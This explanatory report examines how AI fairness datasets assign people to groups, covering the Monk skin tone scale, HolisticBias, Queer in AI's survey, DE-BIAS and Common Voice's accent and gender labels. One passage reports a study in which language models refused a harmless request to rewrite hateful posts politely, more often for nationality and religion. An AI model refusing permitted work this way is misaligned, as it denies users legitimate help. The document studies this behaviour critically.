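These figures are high partly because the people pictured varied widely in skin tone. If the annotators' errors have a variance of 1 and the people are spread evenly over all ten steps, the variance in skin tone is 8.25 and the correlation is 8.25/(8.25 + 1), or 0.89. If the same annotators rated people spread evenly over steps 3 to 6, the variance in skin tone would be only 1.25 and the correlation would fall to 0.56. Developers whose photographs cover a narrow range of skin tones may therefore see less agreement.

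A second test makes this less of a worry for large collections. The team repeated the exercise on 86,809 faces from Open Images, a collection of ordinary photographs in which lighter skin is much more common. Agreement was still between 0.875 and 0.91 in each country.

Annotators in different countries nevertheless used the scale differently, and the differences were statistically significant in both sets of images. A smaller exercise, with five professional photographers in India and five in the United States, gives an example. For a person whom Monk had placed at step 6, the Indian photographers tended to choose steps 3 to 5 and the Americans steps 5 to 7. If a tester counted steps 6 to 10 as dark skin, this person's group could depend on where the annotators lived. The smaller exercise is weak evidence by itself, and much less convincing than the larger study, because only three of its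 36 comparisons showed a significant difference and chance alone would produce about two.

### How many annotators are enough?

Averaging several people's ratings gives a more reliable label than relying on one person. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how much more reliable:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here *r* is the reliability of one annotator's rating, *k* is the number of annotators and *R* is the reliability of their average rating. The lowest agreement in the study was 0.82, for images in worse light. With *r* at that value, two annotators give an *R* of (2 × 0.82)/(1 + 0.82), or about 0.90. Five give (5 × 0.82)/(1 + 4 × 0.82), or about 0.96. Adding the second annotator raises *R* by 0.08, while adding the next three raises it by only 0.06 in total.

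The formula assumes that annotators make independent errors, so ratings that are too light and too dark tend to cancel out. It does not help with errors that all annotators share. If every annotator in one country rates three photographs at steps 2, 4 and 7, and every annotator in another rates them at 4, 6 and 9, agreement within each country is perfect, but the countries differ by two steps on every photograph. Hiring a hundred more annotators in the first country would not change that difference.

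Schumann and colleagues recommend spreading annotators across at least five regions. One annotator per region is probably enough for well-lit images. For difficult images, or images of unknown quality, they suggest two per region, or ten in total. Projects commonly use three, so this would be a large increase for a small team. Schumann and colleagues spent about $780,000 on annotators for their own study, which included the Open Images sample.

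They also suggest that developers who know where a system will be used should consider hiring annotators there. That seems better than a global average for learning how people in one place see each other. If annotators in one country put Samira at step 3 and those in another put her at step 5, the average is step 4, which neither group chose. Schumann and colleagues published the individual labels with the annotators' countries, so other researchers can study these differences.

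### Whose rating is the correct one?

Annotators can agree and still be wrong, so Schumann and colleagues also compared the annotators' ratings with Monk's. The median of the labels from all five countries was within one step of Monk's rating for 18 of the 19 people, and the average distance was 0.78 of a step in both good and poor light. The photographers came within one step of Monk's rating for 88.9% of images in India and 83.4% in the United States. Random guesses on a ten-step scale would be that close about 28% of the time if the people were spread evenly across the steps.

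An earlier version of the paper, which the FAccT conference rejected, described Monk only as an expert in the scale. The conference's reviewers asked what qualified this person to set the correct answer for a trait that the paper itself called subjective. The team replied that it had left out his name because the review was anonymous. The new version names him as the scale's creator and cites his research on skin tone.

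This answers the question about Monk's credentials but not the more basic objection. If people in Ghana and Hungary see the same face differently, a Harvard sociologist's rating is one more point of view, however much he knows about the subject. His judgement is a sensible standard for the narrower question of whether annotators use the scale as its creator intended, and the results suggest that they mostly do. Monk is also one of the paper's authors, so the study compared annotators with a member of its own team.

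The comparison did not include self-ratings from the 19 people in the photographs. These would have been easy to collect and would have shown whether Monk and the annotators saw the people's skin tones as they themselves did. The self-ratings could also have been wrong, since Cook and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own skin did not always match an instrument's measurements.

### The effect of race on ratings

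Cook and colleagues, funded by the Department of Homeland Security, measured volunteers' skin with a colorimeter, a hand-held device that lights a small patch of skin and records its colour. Its most important reading is lightness (L*), which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. The volunteers' skin ranged from about 30 to 70.

In the first experiment, volunteers rated their own skin on three scales. White volunteers chose lighter steps than Black volunteers whose skin had the same measured lightness.

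| Scale | Gap between Black and white volunteers, in steps | Change in L* equal to one step | Gap in L* units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 0.3 | 14.7 | 4.7 |
| Cook and colleagues' scale | 1.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Monk | 1.2 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

The effect of race, measured in units of lightness (L*), was largest on Monk's scale. It was about the same number of steps on Monk's scale as on the team's own, but each of Monk's steps corresponds to a bigger change in lightness. The effect was smallest on the Fitzpatrick scale, but that scale is not the best measure, because answers to its questions about sunburn were the most weakly related to measured skin colour.

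These results complicate the case for self-identification. If people label themselves on Monk's scale, white people who choose step 5 will tend to have darker skin than Black people who choose the same step. A camera test would then compare groups whose skin reflects different amounts of light. Some volunteers may have compared themselves with friends and relatives, which is a reasonable way to describe your own complexion but a poor way to predict what a sensor will record.

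The effect was larger when people rated others. In the second experiment, about 1,500 volunteers rated photographs of eight people, four Black and four white, on one of the two ten-step scales. On Monk's scale, they placed white people about 2.1 steps lighter than Black people with the same measured lightness, and raters of every race did this.

Cook and colleagues present this as evidence against Schumann and colleagues' advice to use more annotators from more places. Averaging across countries can balance out habits that differ between countries, but not a bias that nearly everyone shares. Comparing annotators with Monk would not reveal that bias if he shares it.

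The size of the bias is uncertain. The eight people included only two pairs of a Black person and a white person with similar measured lightness, so an unusual face in either pair could greatly affect the result. Cook and colleagues were also promoting a rival scale, but they found almost the same bias, 2.2 steps, on their own scale.

Human raters allowed for differences between cameras better than simple software did. The measured lightness of the same faces differed by about 23 L* units between two of the cameras, but people's ratings differed by the equivalent of only about 6. Schumann and colleagues had tried using software to match the average skin colour in a photograph to the closest Monk shade, but the results were inaccurate. People seem to correct for the lighting in a picture, but they also take the person's apparent race into account.

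A biased skin tone rating may still suit a test for discrimination in hiring, since employers probably share the bias. An instrument's measurement of skin tone is better for testing a camera or a medical sensor.

### Comparing the scales with instruments

Lipnick and colleagues, who again include Monk, studied the problem for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Some work worse on dark skin, so manufacturers need to test them on enough dark-skinned people. The team assessed the skin tone of 789 healthy volunteers and intensive care patients in San Francisco, using instruments and several scales. The Fitzpatrick scale has no standard set of colours, so they used a six-colour version of the kind found online.

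Their main instrument reading was the individual typology angle (ITA), which combines lightness with *b\**, a measure of how yellow the skin is:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π

Lower angles mean darker skin. Researchers have commonly counted angles below −30° as dark, and Lipnick and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of −50°. Someone with an *L\** of 35 and a *b\** of 15 has an angle of −45°, so they would count as dark under the first limit but not the second.

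| Definition of dark skin | Share of the group counted as dark |
|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick Types V and VI, judged by eye | 26% |
| Person identifies as Black or African American | 23% |
| Monk's three darkest steps | 16% |
| ITA below −30° | 14% |
| ITA below −50° | 7% |

A manufacturer could therefore report that a quarter of its test group had dark skin when only 7% met the strictest definition. The share also depended on where the team took the reading. With the −30° limit, 13.6% counted as dark from forehead readings, but only 5.1% from readings on the inner upper arm, which gets less sun.

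A study in Rotterdam gives more support to Monk's scale. *Raising the standard for skin tone labels*, a 2026 conference poster by Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues, reports on 517 patients at dermatology clinics. A trained investigator rated each patient on both scales, and then patients rated themselves without knowing the investigator's ratings. Agreement between the two was 0.91 on Monk's scale and 0.76 on Fitzpatrick's, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Monk ratings also matched the instrument readings more closely.

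This result is compatible with those from Cook and colleagues, because patients and investigators can agree with each other and still share a tendency to see white people as lighter than their measured colour. It also suggests that people can label themselves on Monk's scale about as well as a trained stranger can, which removes one common reason for not asking them.

Neighbouring steps on both scales overlapped considerably in measured colour. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2025 draft guidance on pulse oximeters groups Monk's steps into three bands (1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10). In Rotterdam, 67% of the middle band overlapped with the light band and 63% with the dark band. Diamantidis and colleagues conclude that researchers testing medical AI should measure skin colour with instruments where they can. Researchers can do this in a clinic, but developers can't do it for the millions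 of photographs they copy from the web.

People also have to decide how an instrument's readings translate into categories, such as whether a spectrophotometer reading of −45° counts as dark. Lipnick and colleagues argue that the usual limit for "dark" is too light and leaves people with the darkest skin underrepresented in tests. Those patients have a strong claim to help set the limit because they have the most to lose if a manufacturer can fill its "dark" group with people with lighter skin.

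## HolisticBias and Queer in AI: collecting the words people use and grouping them

People describe their ethnicity, gender or disability in hundreds of words. Two projects collected some of these from the people the words describe. In 2022, Meta released HolisticBias, a list of identity terms for testing language models. Queer in AI, a network of queer researchers, runs an annual survey in which members can write their own answers. Both projects then had to sort the words into groups, and most of the people who supplied words had much less say in the sorting.

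### How Meta collected 594 terms

Eric Michael Smith and four colleagues created HolisticBias because existing tests of language models covered only a few kinds of identity. It is a set of terms, nouns and sentence templates that a tester combines, and it does not label individual people. For example, "disabled", "parent" and "I am a ..." together make "I am a disabled parent". The tester gives such sentences to a model and compares the replies. If the reply to "I am a parent" is a friendly question and the reply to "I am a disabled parent" offers condolences, the model has probably learned to treat disability as a misfortune. The original 594 terms, combined with 30 nouns and 26 templates, produce more than 450,000 sentences.

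The team built the list in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote down terms for each axis, which is their word for a type of identity, such as age or religion.
2. They looked for related terms using word embeddings, which represent words as numbers so that words with similar uses are close together, and WordNet, a database that links words by meaning.
3. More than two dozen contributors reviewed the terms. They included experts and people with lived experience of the identities concerned.
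4. Meta published the list, and Meta AI invited anyone to contribute more terms.

HiTZ Center's *HolisticBiasEus*, a Basque adaptation, gives all 13 of the list's axes: ability, age, body type, characteristics, cultural, gender and sex, nationality, political ideology, race and ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, and "nonce". The nonce axis holds made-up words, so only the other 12 describe people.

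The reviewers could add words that the software might miss. Researchers use word embeddings to find words similar to the ones they already have, and this works best for words that are common in written text. A search starting from "Moroccan" might well find "Algerian" and miss "Amazigh", the word Samira uses for herself, which a reviewer with Moroccan parents could have added. But two dozen reviewers across 12 axes is about two per axis, which is very few for something as varied as disability or religion. The terms are also in American English, so a reviewer in Brussels or Lagos might have wanted a different list.

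Reviewing a draft staff wrote is somewhere between "consult" and "involve" on the scale of participation. Contributors could argue about words, but the axes seem to have come from Meta's team.

Some words are contested within the group they describe. Many disabled people dislike "handicapped", although other people still use it. The HolisticBias team kept some of these terms and marked them as "dispreferred" or "polarizing". This makes sense for a test, because people will use those words with a chatbot, and it should respond decently to the people they describe. A tester who wants only the terms that groups prefer can filter out the rest. However, the marks don't show who objects to a term or why, and somebody still had to decide how much disagreement makes a term "polarizing".

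### Changes to the list after its release

The list did grow. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023), in which researchers translated some of the sentences into other languages, describes the dataset as it stood about a year after its release, with more than 600 terms. Later in 2023, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues used version 1.1, with more than 700 terms, in *ROBBIE*.

It is unclear whether any of the new terms came from outside Meta. The ROBBIE team worked at Meta and included three of the five people who created HolisticBias, so they may have come up with the terms themselves. The code repository has instructions for contributors. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the repository's last update was in August 2024, and it had six open issues that November. The repository also holds several other Meta projects, so the update and the issues may not concern HolisticBias.

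People who write code can answer this kind of open invitation more easily than others. A software developer can propose a change to a repository in minutes, but a retired Deaf teacher who objects to a term would first have to learn that the list exists and then how to use the website. Meta could have written to disability organisations every year to ask for corrections, which would have taken more staff time but reached people who do not write code.

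Changes also don't reach everyone who uses the list. *RobustDebias* (2026), a study of reducing bias in language models, still used 594 terms more than two years after the longer version came out. If a community had persuaded Meta to add a word in 2023, that study would not have included it.

The HiTZ Center at the University of the Basque Country changed the list more thoroughly by adapting it to Basque, but it kept all 13 axes. Translators have to reconsider individual words because many have no exact equivalent, but they can keep the axes without discussing whether Basque speakers would divide identity the same way.

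### How testers have used the terms

Esiobu and colleagues used the list so that every term could affect the result. They put the terms into prompts such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as", had language models continue them, and used a classifier to judge whether the result was disrespectful. They then calculated the share of subgroups that might have an above-average rate of disrespectful text, allowing for chance. The share ranged from 57% to 85%, depending on the model. The models dated from 2023 or earlier and lacked the later training that makes chatbots more polite, so the figures provide little evidence about current products.

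The percentages are consistent with 774 subgroups, which suggests that each term counted as its own subgroup. The four other sets of prompts in the overall score seem to have had only 69 subgroups in total. HolisticBias terms therefore made up about 92% of that score, and adding a term would have changed it slightly.

Counting every term separately gives more weight to communities with more words. Suppose a list has 40 words for one community and four for another, and a model is disrespectful only about the second. The model then has a problem with 4 of 44 terms (9%), but with one of two communities (50%). People who contribute words affect the first figure, but they would need a say in how the words are grouped to decide which figure a tester reports.

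Other researchers have used far fewer groups. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tests whether a method of protecting people's data during training also changes a model's biases. It uses 6,020 HolisticBias prompts but compares only men with women and white people with Black people. *RobustDebias* evaluates only gender, race and religion, and uses a subset of the sentences because the full set is so large. Such choices are reasonable in a study with a narrow question or a limited budget. But comparing only men with women leaves out non-binary people, even if a contributor had persuaded Meta to include a word for them.

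The axes can also be useful without the terms. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in polite language. The models sometimes refused, although the request was harmless. To find out which posts they refused most often, the team had another language model, Phi-4, sort the posts by HolisticBias axis. A post could belong to more than one. For each axis, the team then calculated this ratio:

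R = (share of refused posts on the axis) / (share of all posts on the axis)

If posts about religion are 10% of the collection and 15% of the refusals, R is 1.5, so models refuse them more often than expected. R averaged 1.63 for nationality and 1.49 for religion, but 0.81 for gender and sex. For race and ethnicity, it was between 1.16 and 1.30.

Separating nationality from race and ethnicity was important to this result. An insult about Moroccans in Belgium could concern nationality, ethnicity or both, and Phi-4 had to classify it. If one axis had covered all three categories, the ratio might have been less striking and there would have been no conclusion about nationality. The people who reviewed the terms for Meta in 2022 may not have expected other researchers to use the headings above those terms to classify hate speech.

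### How Queer in AI groups free-text answers

Queer in AI is a volunteer-run organisation that had about 870 members in more than 47 countries in 2023. Its volunteers run it mostly through the messaging service Slack. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), who are members, explain in their case study *Queer In AI* that the organisation began with a president and officers but dropped these roles after two years, partly because no small group could represent all queer people. Members can now read most of the organisers' discussions and join in.

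Queer in AI uses the answers to its survey to plan mentoring and other programmes, and to support its requests that conferences and funders change their forms. The survey is not an AI dataset, but it is relevant here because the organisers explained in detail how they grouped ethnicity answers, which creators of AI datasets seldom do.

Eight members designed the questions, with help from scholars of gender theory. Five of the eight are transgender, and five are Black, Indigenous or people of colour. Respondents can skip any question, remain anonymous and choose several genders or sexual orientations, and many questions accept free text. The published gender counts for 2021–22 add up to 383, but 252 people took part, so a form that allowed only one gender per person would have lost at least a third of those entries.

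To group the ethnicity answers, some of the organisers first read them all. They asked other organisers and affinity groups (organisations for under-represented researchers) for feedback, then settled on a set of categories. The published table has 13: Black/African/African-American, Caucasian, Central Asian, East Asian, Hispanic, Jewish, Latinx, Middle Eastern, Mixed, South Asian, Southeast Asian, West Asian and Unaggregated. They followed these rules:

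- An answer with the word "mixed" or "half" counts as Mixed.
- An answer that mentions several categories counts in each of them.
- In an answer such as "Korean-American", only "Korean" counts. This followed a discussion among members.
- Someone who writes only "Asian" goes into a regional Asian category according to their country of origin, or into Unaggregated if they did not give one.
- An answer that none of the other categories describes well, such as "person of colour", is Unaggregated.

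Respondents' own words influenced some category names. The organisers consider "Middle Eastern" Eurocentric and recognise that it overlaps with "West Asian", but they kept it because several people had used it. They hope to improve it after consulting the communities concerned. They were less consistent about "white", which they counted as "Caucasian" in their worked example.

### Ten answers, grouped by these rules

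The ten people below are invented. The last column follows Queer in AI's rules where they give a clear result. Grouping Samira's answer requires a judgement because the categories include no North African group.

| Answer | Country of origin | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| White | United Kingdom | Caucasian |
| Half Black, half white | United States | Mixed; Black; Caucasian |
| Black and white | United States | Black; Caucasian |
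| Mixed | Brazil | Mixed |
| Chinese-American | United States | East Asian |
| Asian | India | South Asian |
| Asian | Malaysia | Southeast Asian |
| Asian | No answer | Unaggregated |
| Tamil Dalit | India | South Asian |
| Amazigh (Samira) | Belgium | Unaggregated |

These ten people produce 13 entries. Three are Caucasian, two each are Mixed, Black, South Asian and Unaggregated, and one each is East Asian and Southeast Asian. Queer in AI hides the exact count for any category with three or fewer responses, so a table based on these ten people would contain no exact numbers. If 20 people had given each of the ten answers, the table would show 60 Caucasian entries from 200 people. That is 30% of the people but 23% of the 260 entries, and a reader could easily confuse the two percentages.

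The second and third people may have the same family background, but only the one who wrote "half" counts as Mixed. If 20 people gave each answer, the table would show 40 Mixed people, although 60 had described a mixed background. The Brazilian who wrote "Mixed" counts as Mixed, but nobody can tell which other groups to count them in.

Country of origin is a helpful clue but can mislead. If the Malaysian respondent's grandparents came from southern India, the rule would still classify this person as Southeast Asian, when they might have chosen South Asian. The rule also puts the Chinese-American respondent in the same group as someone who grew up in Beijing, which would be a problem for an organiser trying to count how many members might need help with visas.

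The Tamil Dalit respondent shares a category with the other Indian respondent, so the table doesn't show caste. Queer in AI has acknowledged that its organisers lack diversity in caste, among other things, and a separate count would help it judge whether this was improving. But a count that small could expose someone to caste discrimination.

Samira's answer is grouped under "Unaggregated" with that of an Asian person who gave no country. The label accurately shows that organisers could not place these people, whereas a forced choice of "Middle Eastern" would have looked more precise than it was. But the group is very poorly suited to a fairness assessment, because the people in it may have nothing else in common.

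In the real survey, only six ethnicity answers were left in Unaggregated, compared with 16 for gender and 29 for sexual orientation, so the organisers placed nearly all the ethnicity answers in a group. It is harder to know whether the respondents would have agreed with every placement, because the feedback came from organisers and affinity groups, and the account does not describe asking individual respondents to check their own category.

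Queer in AI shared the decision more than Meta did, since community members grouped the answers themselves and published their rules. This comes close to "empower" for the organisation as a whole, but individual members have less control. Only a handful of organisers can see the raw answers, which protects people who are not openly queer but also prevents most members from checking the groups. Of the eight people who designed the questions, four were from North America and none was from South Asia, although South Asian was the second-largest ethnicity category. Some of the four North Americans may have South Asian families, and the people who designed the questions did not necessarily group the answers.

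### Writing about disputed words in museum catalogues

DE-BIAS, a European project, collected now-offensive terms that museums and archives often use to describe old photographs, films and objects. Between January 2023 and December 2024, 11 partners in seven countries built a vocabulary of 687 terms in Dutch, English, French, German and Italian, with an explanation of each. The tool in *Don’t Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (2025) uses the vocabulary to find these terms in catalogue records and explain their history, so a curator can keep the original description and warn readers about it.

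Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium compiled the first version from existing glossaries and early workshops with communities. Beirigo and Groot (2024) report in *D2.2 Community Interactions* that four partners held workshops on antisemitic language, LGBTQIA+ identities, and the Congolese and Surinamese communities whose histories appear in Belgian and Dutch collections. The project paid community members who took part. Many participants were also curators, researchers or archivists. One London workshop was attended by seven staff from the Victoria and Albert Museum's LGBTQ working group. They knew the catalogues well, but their views may differ from those of people who don't work in museums.

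Workshop participants did not always agree. In Frankfurt in December 2023, they argued about words that German had borrowed from Yiddish, such as "Mischpoke" (family). Some considered the words discriminatory when German speakers used them, and others thought they enriched the language. Project staff added the words to the vocabulary with a description of the disagreement, then raised them again with nine people at a second workshop in August 2024. That group concluded that the words were not antisemitic in themselves but could be in some contexts.

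Staff had not yet decided what to do about "Mädel" (girl) when Beirigo and Groot wrote their report. The Nazis used the word in the name of their girls' organisation, but many Germans still use it innocently. Participants could not agree on whether to flag it, and staff worried that the tool would raise too many false alarms. Describing both sides of a disagreement works well in a glossary, but it would not settle how to count people in a fairness test.

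Participants in the same workshop wanted a German film database to mention more clearly that certain film-makers were Jewish and that the Nazis had persecuted them. But some of those film-makers may not have thought of being Jewish as important until the Nazis forced it on them. The participants compromised by revising biographies of historical figures and leaving those of living people alone. Staff at the film institute that runs the database accepted this but recognised that it would need further thought.

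DE-BIAS is more open about words than about categories. In *Editorial Guidelines for the DE-BIAS Vocabulary*, Rose and Welter invite community members, curators and researchers to propose terms, explain why they are offensive and suggest alternatives. Contributors must give their names and list their sources, including any community event, which makes entries much easier to trace than in HolisticBias. Editors decide when an entry is ready for the tool.

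Every entry also needs at least one category from a fixed list of 14, which includes race, ethnicity, religion, gender and class. Antisemitism and Nazism have their own categories, but hostility to Muslims does not. Someone who submitted an insulting word for Muslims would probably have to choose religion, perhaps with race or ethnicity. They could leave a remark for the editors, but they couldn't add a category on the form. DE-BIAS describes the vocabulary as a "living document" open to contributions, and staff did revise entries after discussion at the Frankfurt workshops, but the list of categories seems much less likely to change.

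A fixed list lets a curator search for entries on a subject without guessing which word each contributor used. A poor category also has fairly small consequences, because a curator who opens an entry sees the full explanation.

### Letting people choose their own group

Respondents could decide what happens when a researcher can't report their answer separately. A session at SIPS (2026), a psychology conference, was about researchers who drop people with rare identities from their analyses. Its organisers planned to present ways to keep these people in a study by letting them choose how researchers use their data. *Your Identity, Your Choice* (Dobar, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on participatory demographic categorisation, takes up a related idea in research on who takes part in computing.

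Queer in AI could add a question below the free-text box, such as "If too few people give your answer for us to report it, where should we count you?" Respondents could choose one or more broader groups, or ask the organisers to leave the answer out. The Malaysian respondent could choose South Asian, and organisers would not need to guess a group from a country. The question would have to be on the original form because the survey is anonymous, and organisers could not contact people afterwards without collecting their names.

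This would improve how people are assigned to groups, but the organisers would still choose which broader groups to offer. If the list had no North African option, Samira could only choose "Middle Eastern" or nothing. Before the survey opened, organisers could post a draft of the results table, filled with invented answers like the ten above, and ask members which groups they would merge or split. People who have never worked with data can comment on a table like that much more easily than on an abstract set of rules. Sheppard and colleagues' framework for queer speech data would likewise have participants make important decisions before recording began.

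When people refuse to have their answers merged into a larger group, they can affect whether other people's results are reported. Suppose a researcher reports results only for groups of at least ten, and six people write "Amazigh" while nine write "North African". Merging them makes a group of 15, which is still large enough if two of the six refuse to join. But if all six refuse, the other nine get no result either. A developer could respect each refusal and explain this consequence on the form, or could let the 15 people discuss it as a group.

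Merging the two answers without asking would guarantee a result, and a statistician might reasonably prefer that if the test concerned a serious medical risk. The researcher could publish the rules and keep the original answers securely, so that a later team could divide the group again once more people had taken part. A similar choice arises in Common Voice, a volunteer speech project that lets contributors describe their accents in their own words, when someone wants to compare accents. In both cases, keeping only the merged label would save storage and reduce the risk of exposing someone, but later teams could not undo the first team's grouping.

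## Common Voice: contributors change the accent and gender labels

Common Voice is a speech dataset that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, builds with volunteers. Some volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, and others check that the recordings match the text. Anyone can download the dataset to train or test speech recognition. Contributors can choose to state their age, gender and accent. Mozilla Foundation's *Why metadata matters* explains that speech technology is unlikely to work well for people whose accent is missing from the data, so the team uses these answers to find out who is missing.

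At first, contributors picked their gender from male, female and other, and their accent from a fixed list for each language. The English list had 16 named accents, most of which covered one or more countries. For example, one option covered both Jamaica and Bermuda, and another covered Pakistan, India and Sri Lanka. Anyone who wanted to add an accent had to propose it on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code.

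Common Voice has since changed its accent and gender labels. It asked contributors about accents several times between 2019 and 2021, but there is no sign that it asked them about the gender options before announcing new ones in 2024.

### Linguists doubted that people know their own accents

In May 2019, Mozilla Common Voice staff posted a proposal, *Feedback needed*, on the project's forum and invited comments. They suggested asking people where their accent came from, with a country, a region or, preferably, the nearest city as the answer. Staff hoped for consensus but named one colleague, George Roter, as the "ultimate decision maker", so contributors knew from the start that they were only being consulted.

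Contributors soon gave examples of people whose accents could not be described by a place on a map. One described native Arabic speakers who had learned English at British or American boarding schools and spoke it throughout their youth. Another mentioned Germans whose speech reflects a Turkish or Russian family background. In *Feedback needed*, a Basque contributor explained that Basque accent areas don't match political regions, so people with different accents might choose the same city. Contributors in China had already discussed this at length and settled on provinces. One of them proposed that every language community draw up its own list of places.

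Someone else suggested letting people attach several tags to their speech, such as "us_midwestern", "urban" and "latino", and having administrators merge duplicates. Staff replied that they could not maintain such a list or look for duplicates in every language.

The strategy that followed the consultation relied even less on self-description. Linguists had told the Mozilla Common Voice team that people are bad at judging how they sound, and that the best clue to someone's accent is where they spent their early life. The team therefore planned to stop asking about accents and instead ask where people had lived for more than five years. Linguists would then group these places into areas with similar pronunciation. The team also planned to publish nothing about regions with fewer than 100 speakers and collect no gender data in countries where doing so could create legal risks.

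This suited the strategy's main purpose, training speech recognition for countries where Mozilla had products. A developer predicting someone's vowels may learn more from a childhood address than from the label "posh". But the boarding school pupils would still be in the wrong group, and linguists would have drawn the boundaries without involving the speakers.

### How contributors got a blank box

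By 2021 the team had changed its mind. It collected views from dozens of contributors through interviews, a survey, online events and GitHub issues. In *Weekly Update*, Hillary invited people to two online sessions that September about the accent question. These covered only English-language contributors using desktop computers, with other languages and smaller screens to follow. In the outline in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Community Sessions*, staff demonstrate two ways of entering an accent and then ask for feedback and suggestions, which is "involve" on the scale of participation.

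Mozilla Foundation's *Languages and Common Voice* sets out four problems that emerged from these discussions:

- New communities were unsure whether to register as a language or an accent, and found it hard to change later.
- Communities spread across several countries sometimes felt they had to start a separate language, which divided the recordings into smaller datasets.
- Some people felt that the word "accent" belittled the way they spoke.
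- The platform assumed that each language had one writing system, which is untrue of Serbian and Konkani, for example.

The team responded to the accent problem by letting contributors describe their accents in free text. Contributors can choose from the old list, write in as many accents as they like, or do both. Samira, the Belgian whose parents grew up in Morocco, could describe her French as "Brussels, with a bit of my parents' Tamazight", and nobody would have to approve it. This is close to the tagging idea that staff had rejected in 2019, except that whoever uses the data has to merge the duplicates, instead of an administrator.

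Mozilla dates the change to December 2021, while the researchers Kathy Reid and Elizabeth Williams date it to mid-2022. Mozilla is right, because contributors were already reporting small faults in the new form by 8 December 2021. The thread that announced the feature, Mozilla Common Voice's *New Feature for Accent Capture + Blog post*, was last active on that date, according to the forum's list of threads related to Martín's *Feedback needed* (2019).

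### Languages, variants and accents

The second change was a new label, the variant, which sits between a language and an accent.

| Label | What sets it apart | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Mostly whether speakers can understand one another | The community, with guidance from Mozilla |
| Variant | Vocabulary, grammar and norms that a group within the language shares | The community, up to a limit of ten |
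| Accent | Pronunciation, of a group or of one person | Each contributor |

Mozilla gives Swahili as an example. Congolese Swahili and Chimwiini, which comes from the coast of Somalia, differ in vocabulary and grammar, and their speakers cannot easily understand each other. The old platform could record these differences only as accents. With variants, Swahili speakers can keep one dataset, and developers can still separate Chimwiini from Congolese Swahili.

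Under Mozilla's definition, two forms of speech might count as separate languages if their speakers cannot easily understand each other. But Mozilla also accepts that some communities will want separate languages for historical or political reasons even though their speakers do understand each other. A contributor from Tatoeba, a volunteer collection of translated sentences, had warned in 2019 that Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian speakers would object to having their languages merged to suit a machine learning system. The contributor suggested merging them only behind the scenes.

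Variants give communities more power than most of the arrangements described so far. Mozilla set the limit of ten to keep the system manageable, but communities decide whether to have variants and which ones, and Mozilla calls them the "ultimate deciders". Its announcement contains no voting rule. Mozilla encourages communities to talk to linguists and the wider group of speakers, and promises further guidance. The active Common Voice volunteers may be a few dozen people deciding for millions. If they listed ten variants and left out an eleventh, its speakers could still describe themselves in the accent box, but a developer who filtered the data by variant would not find them.

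Introducing variants has also taken years. In March 2024 the project still had an open call for help with variant support.

### Turning descriptions back into categories

Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, examined how contributors to the English dataset described their accents. They started with 14,822 entries, each of which could name several accents. They merged different wordings of the same accent, such as about ten ways of writing "Midwestern United States", and separated entries that combined several ideas. This left 164 distinct accents, 16 from the fixed list and 148 that contributors had written themselves.

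About two-thirds of the 164 refer to places, from "European" to "Sydney". The rest include "non-native speaker", "academic", "heavy consonants" and "sassy". One describes how a physical change affected the person's speech. In 2019 a contributor asked for a category for people with dysarthria, unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles. A staff member hesitated, partly because training a model would require at least 1,000 voices. People with dysarthria can now mention it in free text without waiting for a category.

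Self-described accents make up 90% of the labels but cover a much smaller share of the speakers. Seventeen people gave "Midwestern United States", eight said they were non-native speakers and seven wrote "Latino". Many other labels had only one speaker each. A tester would have to merge most of these labels into larger groups to calculate a useful error rate.

One contributor wrote "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent". RP, or Received Pronunciation, is the accent traditionally associated with educated speakers in England. Reid and Williams split this into three labels:

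- "Indian", a place
- "Received Pronunciation", a named accent that also suggests a social setting
- "Tinge", the strength of an accent

They also recorded that the three labels had occurred together, linking Indian with RP, Indian with tinge, and RP with tinge. But the links have no direction, so "RP with a tinge of an Indian accent" would produce the same labels and links, even though that speaker probably sounds mostly English and the first speaker mostly Indian. A tester using the split labels could not tell the two apart and might count both as RP speakers.

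Splitting entries does make them searchable. Someone looking for Indian accents would otherwise miss this speaker, whose exact description probably appears only once in the dataset. Common Voice also publishes the original descriptions, so another team can group them differently. However, the speakers had no say in how Reid and Williams interpreted their descriptions, whereas Queer in AI's organisers at least asked affinity groups about the ethnicity categories.

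As a partial solution, Reid and Williams suggest inviting contributors to answer separate questions about region, first language, strength of accent and so on. The speaker could then say that their Indian accent is strong and their RP accent slight. A longer form would probably put some people off, and most contributors already skip the questions about themselves.

Their study is also limited because nobody checks whether a stated accent is accurate, and the fixed list may influence what people write in the box beside it. Reid and Williams worry that detailed accent labels could help someone build software that guesses a caller's background, for use by police or call centres. They decided that being able to test for bias was worth that risk.

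### New gender options in 2024

The Mozilla Foundation announced new gender labels in a post listed under 30 January 2024 on Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice* page. It renamed the question "Sex or Gender" and replaced male, female and other with six options:

- Female/Feminine
- Male/Masculine
- Intersex
- Transgender
- Non-binary
- Don't wish to say

Mozilla said it had kept the old options so long partly for safety, since some contributors live where gender-diverse people face discrimination or violence. Its other reason was interoperability, meaning that data from different sources should work together and with existing software. Many other datasets, and most governments, still use male, female and perhaps other. In TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, the tool for loading a 2020 version of Common Voice allows only three gender values. A programmer would have to change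 such a tool before it could read "non-binary".

But Mozilla recognised that many people found the old options hurtful and that they prevented some research on gender and speech. The six new labels are a compromise. They are few enough to count easily, but contributors can't write in their own, although they can for accents on the same profile page.

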